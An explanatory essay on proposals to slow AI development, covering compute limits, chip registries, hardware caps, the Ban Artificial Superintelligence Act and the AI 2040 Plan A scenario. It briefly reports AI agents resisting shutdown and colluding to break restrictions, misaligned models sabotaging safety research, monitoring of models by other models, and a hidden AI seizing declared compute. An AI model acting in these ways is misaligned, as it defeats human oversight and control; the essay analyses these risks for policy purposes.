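The main limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, far below the ceiling the 2023 signatories wanted. Scher and colleagues set it this low because they don't know at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will make runs of any size more productive. GPT-4's cluster would have needed about four days to reach the limit, but Colossus 2 could reach it in half an hour, so inspectors would have to approve the code before a run started and keep watching the chips afterwards.

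The separate limit on further training addresses a gap in the 2023 letter, which allowed laboratories to keep refining existing systems. That exception matters much more now that reinforcement learning produces so much of the progress. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Although states could not stop people from running these models, they could stop large modifications to them. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the additional training behind OpenAI's early reasoning models is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 150 times the proposed limit.

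Scher and colleagues think that a voluntary halt, like the one the 2023 signatories wanted, or a purely national one would soon fail. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, developers in another country would catch up within a couple of years. Gan estimates that catching up after an American pause would take about a year, because a follower learns less from a leader that has stopped. On either estimate, a halt lasting decades would have to cover every country.

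### How many chips would inspectors have to find?

Under the draft, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. States would have 120 days to register these clusters and gather them into declared sites. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

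The limit is low enough that someone cheating with a permitted cluster would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. An appendix to the draft estimates how quickly authorities could register clusters of different sizes.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities register it by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
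| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, which is nearly three times as fast as the 16-bit settings used to calculate the half-hour figure for Colossus 2. The last row conflicts with the 120-day deadline, and Scher and colleagues concede that finding such small clusters would be hard. They think intelligence services could probably locate a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents from its size and power consumption. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that they aren't disguised data centers.

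Most large data centers would stay where they are. Their owners could keep the chips and continue serving customers with existing models, which would avoid much of the financial loss from leaving a site idle. But if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them to larger sites, where they could use them remotely.

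The task has grown about 125-fold since the 2023 letter. In the table, the share of chips in small clusters and the share that inspectors overlook are assumptions. The times use the same settings as the previous table.

| | Early 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents to monitor | about 400,000 | about 50 million |
| H100-equivalents to move, if 5 percent are in small clusters | 20,000 | 2.5 million |
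| H100-equivalents overlooked, if inspectors find 99 percent | 4,000 | 500,000 |
| Time for all the overlooked chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 34 minutes |

The overlooked chips would probably be scattered, so nobody could easily use all of them for one run. But the comparison supports Scher and colleagues' argument against registering only new chips. They say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total, so existing chips would matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them, as critics of the plan might predict.

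The number of sites has probably grown less than the number of chips, because companies have put so much of the new hardware in very large data centers. Even so, Epoch AI's catalogue in September covered only 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If that share stayed the same, about 22 million of the 40 million H100-equivalents likely to be in operation at the end of 2026 would be at sites outside the catalogue. If those sites held 10,000 each on average, inspectors would have to find 2,200 sites. At that average, all the chips delivered by the time of the 2023 letter would have fit into 40 sites.

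A cluster can also be smaller now and still exceed the 16-H100 limit. Exceeding it took more than 50 A100s in early 2023 and now takes seven of the chips used at Colossus 2.

Another year of growth at the 2026 rate would add about 80 million H100-equivalents to the register. Scher and colleagues also expect delay to change who owns the chips. They think governments probably don't have large secret data centers yet, but may build them once they recognise the strategic importance of superintelligence. The supply chain could also spread beyond the few companies that now make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Secret sites would damage a treaty more than the other effects, since inspectors can easily find another data center like Colossus 2.

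Under the draft, factories could keep making chips if inspectors tracked each one from the factory to a declared site. The United States and China could also limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth. The 2023 letter had no such safeguard against a compute overhang.

### Limits built into the chips

A few months before the Statement appeared, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button". One co-author represents PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. Under the proposal, manufacturers would build restrictions into the hardware, such as a cap on FLOP or a licence without which a chip stops working. Sellers would check their customers' identities and enter each chip in a global register, and governments would restrict exports and set production quotas.

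They compare this system to income tax. Legislators define what people owe, employers withhold it before paying workers, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. A built-in cap works like withholding because it prevents violations instead of punishing them. The 2023 signatories had offered no way to prevent or punish violations.

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster as examples of possible thresholds. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. No known cluster came close to that size in early 2023, but a company could now reach 10²⁵ FLOP in little more than three days on a cluster just under the threshold. A cluster threshold this high would make inspectors' work far easier, but it would catch far fewer violations.

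Because better methods make any fixed compute limit less effective, Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to revise the limit regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests with less compute. Under MIRI's proposal, the head of the treaty organisation could make an urgent change immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed.

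The main difficulty with built-in limits is the hardware that companies have already bought. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the necessary technology isn't ready, and warn that the opportunity to act could disappear within a few years. If growth continued at its current rate and manufacturers started adding the restrictions at the end of 2027, chips equivalent to about 130 million H100s would exist without them. Governments would have to find and modify those chips, or wait for them to wear out.

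### Restricting research

Chip controls alone would not stop developers from finding better methods, which Scher and colleagues assume cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. To provide the same protection, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. States would then have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Progress can also come suddenly, and by one estimate they cite, the transformer equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

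They therefore want states to ban research into:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways to train powerful models outside monitored sites;
- better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them.

Researchers could still develop specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. The 2023 letter had not asked for a halt to most of this research, so laboratories could have spent the six-month pause improving their methods for the next large training run.

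*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to support or check compliance with such a ban. It cites a study of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. If it tried to use a monitored site, inspectors could notice unfamiliar methods in its code.

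It may be easier to watch the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective at exposing secret projects. He suggests copying a US financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also expects most people to obey a criminal ban, and guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That would slow progress dramatically, but the guess rests on little evidence.

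AI systems that can do research would make these methods less useful. A secret project currently needs both chips and skilled people, and those people can talk to investigators. Once AI can replace them, the project will need only the chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and expects AI to do a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect.

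The draft treaty is most seriously out of date in its assessment of existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by running on chips already in use. By late 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was better than human experts at choosing machine-learning experiments in the *TasteVal* tests. If a treaty let companies run such models freely, the companies could still use them as capable researchers. Inspectors would also have to check what users and companies asked the models to do, and Scher and colleagues had wanted a halt early enough to avoid such invasive controls.

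### A cap on gigawatts

The investor Albert Wenger signed the Statement but proposes a much simpler agreement. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on his blog Continuations, he suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. He argues that self-improving AI would need enormous additional capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay.

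He models verification on nuclear inspections. Countries would declare their gigawatt-scale data centers, account for the chips and memory in them, and admit inspectors. These sites are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because satellites can see them and they give off a lot of heat. But only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle currently exceed a gigawatt before counting the power used for cooling, so companies could avoid the rule by building slightly smaller sites unless it covered those too.

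Power is also an imprecise measure of compute. American sites get more compute from each megawatt than Huawei's do, so equal power quotas would favour the United States over China. Both countries could add compute within their quotas by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Wenger would let other countries build more capacity to serve their own populations, which would require some rule to keep American and Chinese laboratories from renting that capacity.

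His proposal does not restrict existing chips, so research would continue on them. A cap that allowed some construction would slow research less than a complete halt to construction, but it would limit the compute overhang and keep the register in a later treaty shorter.

Wenger also thinks the cap would help AI companies. He argues that their customers have not yet absorbed what current models can do, so the companies could earn more from those models while spending less on construction. They would all gain by slowing down together, though any company that did so alone would lose ground to its competitors. He expects the stock market to fall and would rather it happen now than after companies have borrowed more.

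### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought Congress a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

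The bill has strong penalties, while the 2023 letter had none, but its boundary is less precise than MIRI's. The bill's summary contains no limit on FLOP or chips. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems easily modified to reach human level. Regulators would have to judge each model's abilities, possibly after the developer had trained it.

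Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives this objection some support. It lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the grounds for a ban and describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break the company's restrictions. The sponsors' summary partly answers the objection, since the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a company correct a model without destroying it.

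The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls against foreign projects. These measures would reduce the risk that concerns him only if other countries cooperated, and the American ban would take effect whether or not they did.

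Sanders's data-center moratorium bill would stop construction but allow training on existing chips. The summary of his superintelligence bill describes a pause on development but no limit on construction. If Congress passed only the superintelligence bill, compute would keep accumulating during the pause and be available when it ended.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies supported it. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could "either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

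### Surveillance, force and lost benefits

MIRI's proposals would give governments considerable power over computing and research. Officials could track where AI researchers work, question them, and station auditors in their companies. One of Scher's options would scan every prompt users send to AI systems and every response. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. To reduce this danger, he favours automated checks that pass a case to a human only when necessary.

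Scher and colleagues reply that the present course threatens freedom more. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. This is a strong reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see the proposal as accepting surveillance that is certain to guard against something that may not happen.

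Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both would have to consent to any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to also rely on their own intelligence services, and any member could act against a violator without waiting for approval.

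That action would normally begin with sanctions, but could extend to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and argue that states deter violations better when they are open about the consequences. Their precedents include strikes on Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so an attack on a data center in either country could start a much larger war. A government might cheat anyway if it doubted that its rival would take that risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

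A long halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, including medical advances. Companies could keep offering existing models, and the treaty organisation could approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues admit that the world would forgo useful capabilities and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. In Bostrom's basic model, however, if the initial risk is 10 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is no delay at all, because more of the people alive today would die while waiting than the delay would save. His calculation leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Scher and colleagues also doubt that safety research will progress quickly, which in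 Bostrom's model can make a long wait less worthwhile.

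## Can AI be slowed while compute keeps growing?

MIRI's draft treaty would stop large training runs and tightly control the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could delay superintelligence by a decade and still let companies build. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

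Thomas Larsen led the work. His five co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that they wrote a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

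### The deal and the count

In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, when AI systems are about to take over AI research. The American president proposes it, and China accepts because it is losing the race and fears unemployment, unrest and AI that nobody controls.

Neither government trusts the other, so they start with measures that are crude but easy to check. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are the first to declare their chips. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its chips. MIRI's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, 175 times lower than that threshold.

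According to Hamamoto, the count leaves about 1 percent of sales untraced, mostly smuggled or retired chips. Satellite images reveal half of these, and the two governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he says inspectors could track all but 1.5 percent of existing chips.

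Either figure would improve on the present. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025, more than 3 percent of all AI compute sold by then. Investigators would have some leads, since *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces nearly 300,000 of them through indictments and press reports.

During the first year, developers stop all new training runs but keep serving customers. Each side installs devices in the other's data centers to confirm that the chips run only existing models. Most other countries then join, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium.

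### Audited data centers and open research

Over time, the United States and China move nearly all chips into licensed data centers that the other country can audit. Inspectors at the chip factories make sure new chips go there too. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. For a one-gigawatt campus costing $41 billion, that is an additional $41 million to $410 million.

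Training resumes in 2030 under a capability ceiling that rises at the same pace for both countries. Companies must publish how they train their models, a rule called total research transparency. Customers' conversations stay private. Companies also keep their models' weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to themselves, because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards or use the model in a secret project.

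Open research lets rivals and outside experts notice a dangerous method. It should also slow the search for better methods, since a company that has to publish a discovery gains less from making it. But a company could still profit from being first. According to a reader in the AI Futures Project's forum discussion, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

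Plan A lets hardware grow and is meant to make most of the remaining AI progress come from larger training runs rather than new algorithms. A government can switch off a data center, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. Most other proposals to slow AI restrict hardware, also because it is easier to control than ideas.

### Sixty billion H100s

World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, about 1,200 times the likely total at the end of 2026. This requires yearly growth only slightly below the recent 2.6-fold rate, but sustaining it for eight years would be hard. At Colossus 2's power consumption per unit of compute, 60 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 51,000 gigawatts before cooling.

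The scenario relies on robots to build the factories and power plants, and on an economy that grows by about 50 percent in 2032. The AI Futures Project argues that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to robots that can do this work. A reader with experience in industry disagreed, pointing out that even folding sheet metal is very hard for a machine to learn. If the reader is right, compute will grow much more slowly and some of Plan A's advantages will shrink.

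This much new hardware would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. The AI Futures Project assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the total grows 300-fold by 2034. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 would take about three weeks in 2034.

To prevent this, the two countries put their new data centers where the rival could easily seize them. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to keep the United States from getting them. The roles are reversed at the American sites in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". One reader objected that Mongolia's grid has only about 2 gigawatts of capacity, and the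 group answered that companies would build new power plants alongside the data centers.

Getting back from 60 billion to 200 million would require destroying 99.7 percent of the chips. If even 1 percent survived, the race would restart with three times as much compute as before the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Larsen considers the buildout a good idea only if the threat of destruction is reliable, verification works, and rapid scaling has large benefits, for example because secret projects are a serious danger.

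### The pause in 2035 and the restart in 2040

In 2035, the best models match or surpass top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making them more capable. Companies keep the models in secured data centers with outside connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Models from other companies and countries monitor these models' activity, and people examine anything suspicious.

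Very large numbers of these models then work on alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade for this work. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could finish it in a few years. The difficulty is making the AIs trustworthy first, because a misaligned model might do poor safety research on purpose.

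In the scenario, regulators loosen the limits in 2040 and development resumes. They also hand over so many institutions and so much equipment to AI systems that people could no longer shut them all down. Until then, the Consortium could extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved. Alexander says development restarts in 2040 partly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems they trust say that much time is needed.

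### Why hidden chips matter less

In the branch of the Plan A scenario where China cheats, it hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while companies use about half of the 200 million declared ones for research. A reader asked why China would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies could finish in about one. The reply was that compute drives progress and a hidden project has far too little.

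The square-root rule gives a similar result. If the declared industry could do the remaining research in a year, a hidden project would need:

years = √(declared research compute ÷ hidden compute)

If the declared projects have 100 million H100-equivalents and the hidden one has 500,000, this comes to 14 years. The other rows are based on China having a tenth of the world's compute in 2029 and the United States three-quarters, which is close to their shares today.

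| Chips in the hidden project | H100-equivalents | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| China hides 1.5 percent of its own | 300,000 | 18 |
| China's project in the scenario | 500,000 | 14 |
| All chips smuggled to China through 2025 (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 | 12 |
| The United States hides 1.5 percent of its own | 2,250,000 | 7 |

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that cheating would take more than a decade. This estimate fits China better than the United States, because an American project that began in 2030 could finish in 2037, in the middle of the pause. The calculation leaves out chips that break, which would lengthen these times, and methods published by the declared projects, which would shorten them.

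A growing declared stock of chips reduces the advantage a hidden project would gain by succeeding, but it doesn't slow the project. By 2034, 500,000 chips would be one part in 120,000 of the world's compute, and whoever controlled them would face rivals with vast numbers of expert-level AIs. Scher and colleagues at MIRI count the absolute number of hidden chips because they fear a superintelligence that nobody controls. A large declared stock helps against that danger only if the declared AIs can contain the superintelligence.

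The stock of compute and robots could even help a hidden AI. One forum reader pointed out that a smarter AI built in secret might take over a few percent of the declared clusters, along with the robots produced under Plan A. If the world had little compute and few robots, the AI would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice.

### Plan S and Plan A*

That reader prefers a form of Plan S, the scenario's name for an indefinite halt. The AI Futures Project's version lasts at least a few years, while some supporters want more than 25 years. The project's main worry is that the deal would eventually collapse and the race would resume under worse conditions. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

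Dismantling chip production would make such a collapse less dangerous. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The reader thinks rebuilding and then training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new deal. China's experience suggests the estimate is reasonable. Another reader says China has been working on its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine since about 2019, had a prototype in 2025 and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028.

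One of the scenario's authors called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". But he thought a project with 100,000 hidden chips could gain a real strategic advantage in a world that had given up compute, especially if it kept finding better methods for a decade. The reader replied that AI chips tend to fail after about five years, the project could not replace them, and spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of discovering the project.

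A contributor from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, proposes a third design called Plan A*. Governments would tightly restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue. The contributor expects this to provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many cases.

That estimate depends on how much of the improvement in methods comes from growing compute. If the stock of compute stayed at its 2029 level but methods still improved threefold a year, developers would gain as much in just over five years as they would from Plan A's 300-fold growth in hardware. The same gain would take 15 years if methods improved about 1.5-fold a year, and 30 years if they improved about 1.2-fold. Progress could slow that much if most algorithmic gains depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, but distillation and reinforcement learning might keep it faster.

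| | Plan A | Plan A* | Plan S with dismantled chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden projects | Gain little unless they can seize declared compute | Grow more dangerous as methods improve | Could overtake everyone, but cannot easily replace chips |
| Compute if the deal collapses | 300 times the 2029 stock by 2034, unless owners destroy it | Near the level at which governments capped it | Very little for 10 to 20 years |
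| Need to keep ideas secret | None by design, but an efficient public method could defeat the plan | Increases every year | Lower while chips are scarce |
| Economic cost | One year without training, then slower AI progress | Large losses for chipmakers and builders | A market crash and the loss of advanced chips for other uses |

The size of the crash under Plan S is uncertain. The plan's defender first guessed that Plan A would cost investors at least half as much as dismantling chip production under Plan S. After another participant objected that delaying rapid growth by a century is far worse than delaying it by ten years, the defender lowered that estimate to between 30 and 50 percent. Even Plan A could frighten investors badly, because they could not be sure in the first year that training would resume.

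### What if a much better algorithm appears?

An unexpected improvement in methods could make counting chips pointless. One critic in the forum discussion expects researchers to discover and publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. A cluster of 2,800 H100-equivalents, just small enough to escape Plan A's declaration rule, would need more than 40 years to match the largest training run of 2026. With a method 100 times as efficient, it would need about five months. Ordinary progress would produce that hundredfold gain in two years at the tenfold yearly rate that Anson Ho considers most likely.

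Plan A's large stock of compute adds to the danger, because a breakthrough could run on far more hardware than exists today. The critic wants penalties for spreading advanced methods, and cites the secrecy rules for military radar only to show that such restrictions can work for a long time. The rules for AI would differ because they would aim to slow research everywhere, instead of keeping it from a rival. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones.

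The scenario author who replied was open to stricter rules if they won enough political support, but he thought restricting speech would leave the public less able to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant objected that, under the critic's version, both governments would know about the efficient algorithm and either could secretly run it on a few chips. The critic accepted that this would still probably end in disaster and saw the delay as the main benefit.

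Regulators may also struggle to hold back ordinary improvements. The defender of Plan S imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its model slightly smarter. In his example, the American regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints, and by the time it acts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. He doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. He argued that governments can control chips and factories far more competently because they are physical objects.

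### Does tracking chips require a surveillance state?

Other critics called Plan A a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing the plan's rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and protect their stock from theft, and people outside the industry hardly notice. He expects Plan A to make AI chips one of the most heavily regulated American industries and to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

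Ordinary computers would fall outside the rules. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices nearly doubled, governments might have to cap it or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander points out that the Trump administration introduced several similar controls in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, with little public protest.

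He is persuasive about laptops and phones, and Plan A's high declaration threshold supports him. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s and its ban on some research would restrict ordinary scientific work much more. The comparison with medicines works less well for data centers. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data center, and no drug regulation lets a foreign government close an American factory.

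Alexander concedes that a ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom. Plan A is meant to make up for this by requiring algorithms to be published, so that dozens of companies could build comparable models. But a government could adopt the ban without the publication rule, and that would concentrate power in the companies that already lead.

### Would the agreement form and last?

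Inspections cannot settle who gains from the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the United States kept its lead, China would regard the agreement as containment. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the countries agree only to show each other their research, and that what they then ban depends on their bargaining power.

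Kokotajlo expects continuous negotiation. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though their governments distrusted each other and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. But the two countries had a common enemy. Plan A also has to last more than a decade, while in Gan's main example an agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

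Hamamoto reports that five of the people who wrote Plan A put the chance that governments will adopt it at 3 to 15 percent, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50 percent. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the plan, estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25 percent chance in a race, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers.

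Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that much of China's progress builds on American research, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and allow only 20 percent for research and development.

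## How did AI companies and opponents of a pause change their arguments?

Kokotajlo's advice to regulate American companies first is open to an objection that critics raised within weeks of the 2023 letter. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. Others had doubts about enforcement. Andrew Ng thought only governments could enforce a pause and disliked that prospect, while Bill Gates told Reuters he did not understand who would stop or whether every country would agree to stop.

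Some critics considered the danger itself speculative. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in an online discussion with Ng that it was too early to write safety rules for human-level AI because nobody knew how to build it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan titled their reply *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because laboratories would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger systems.

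The buildout weakened Schmidt's objection somewhat, because American companies have added compute much faster than Chinese ones. It had mixed effects on enforcement, since satellites can detect the largest sites but many more companies now have enough hardware to break a rule. People changed their minds about whether AI is dangerous because of what newer models could do and how some of them behaved, not because of the buildout.

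### Anthropic's position up to June 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as more cautious than OpenAI. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities.

In January 2026, Amodei still thought a substantial slowdown was unrealistic. He argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He saw no way to persuade those states to stop, because AI was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He also described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap. Quartz read the essay as partly an effort to position his company.

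He did see room for a slight slowdown. Democracies could deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

A month later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors went ahead. The buildout supports his argument, because many more companies have the hardware for large training runs than in 2023, so rivals could more easily take the place of one that stopped. Anthropic's need for revenue may also have influenced the decision, but it is hard to say how much.

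By June, the company was discussing a pause again, this time with conditions. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable successors.

The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation. Anthropic had previously supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and serious incidents, because it was unclear what form the risks would take. Amodei said the hacking ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had since made the danger clear.

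Amodei wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government could then block a model's deployment, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The threshold would not limit the size of training runs. He did not ask for a slowdown, though he thought stricter measures might become necessary fairly soon.

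In his essay, Amodei discussed the buildout mainly as a political problem. He said AI companies should cover any electricity price increases their data centers cause, which Anthropic had already pledged to do. He saw hostility to data centers largely as an outlet for economic anxiety about AI, whereas Krueger sees votes against them as evidence that people want to pause AI development itself.

### The employees' petition

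On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to pace AI later, which means slowing capability advances without stopping them completely. Unlike the 2023 signatories, they did not ask for a pause.

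*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Of the total, 267 signed anonymously. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who had weighed the case for restraint in an essay that March. The total had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

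Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The endorsement committed neither company to do anything, but it removed one reason for doubting that a slowdown was possible, because the people who would have to carry it out were now asking for the means to do so. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the laboratories increasingly agreed that they might need to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone, and they wanted government to solve this problem.

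The signatories' stated reason was that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not mention data centers, but the buildout affects their request because the tools they want would have to work on far more chips than in 2023.

### The September appeals

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

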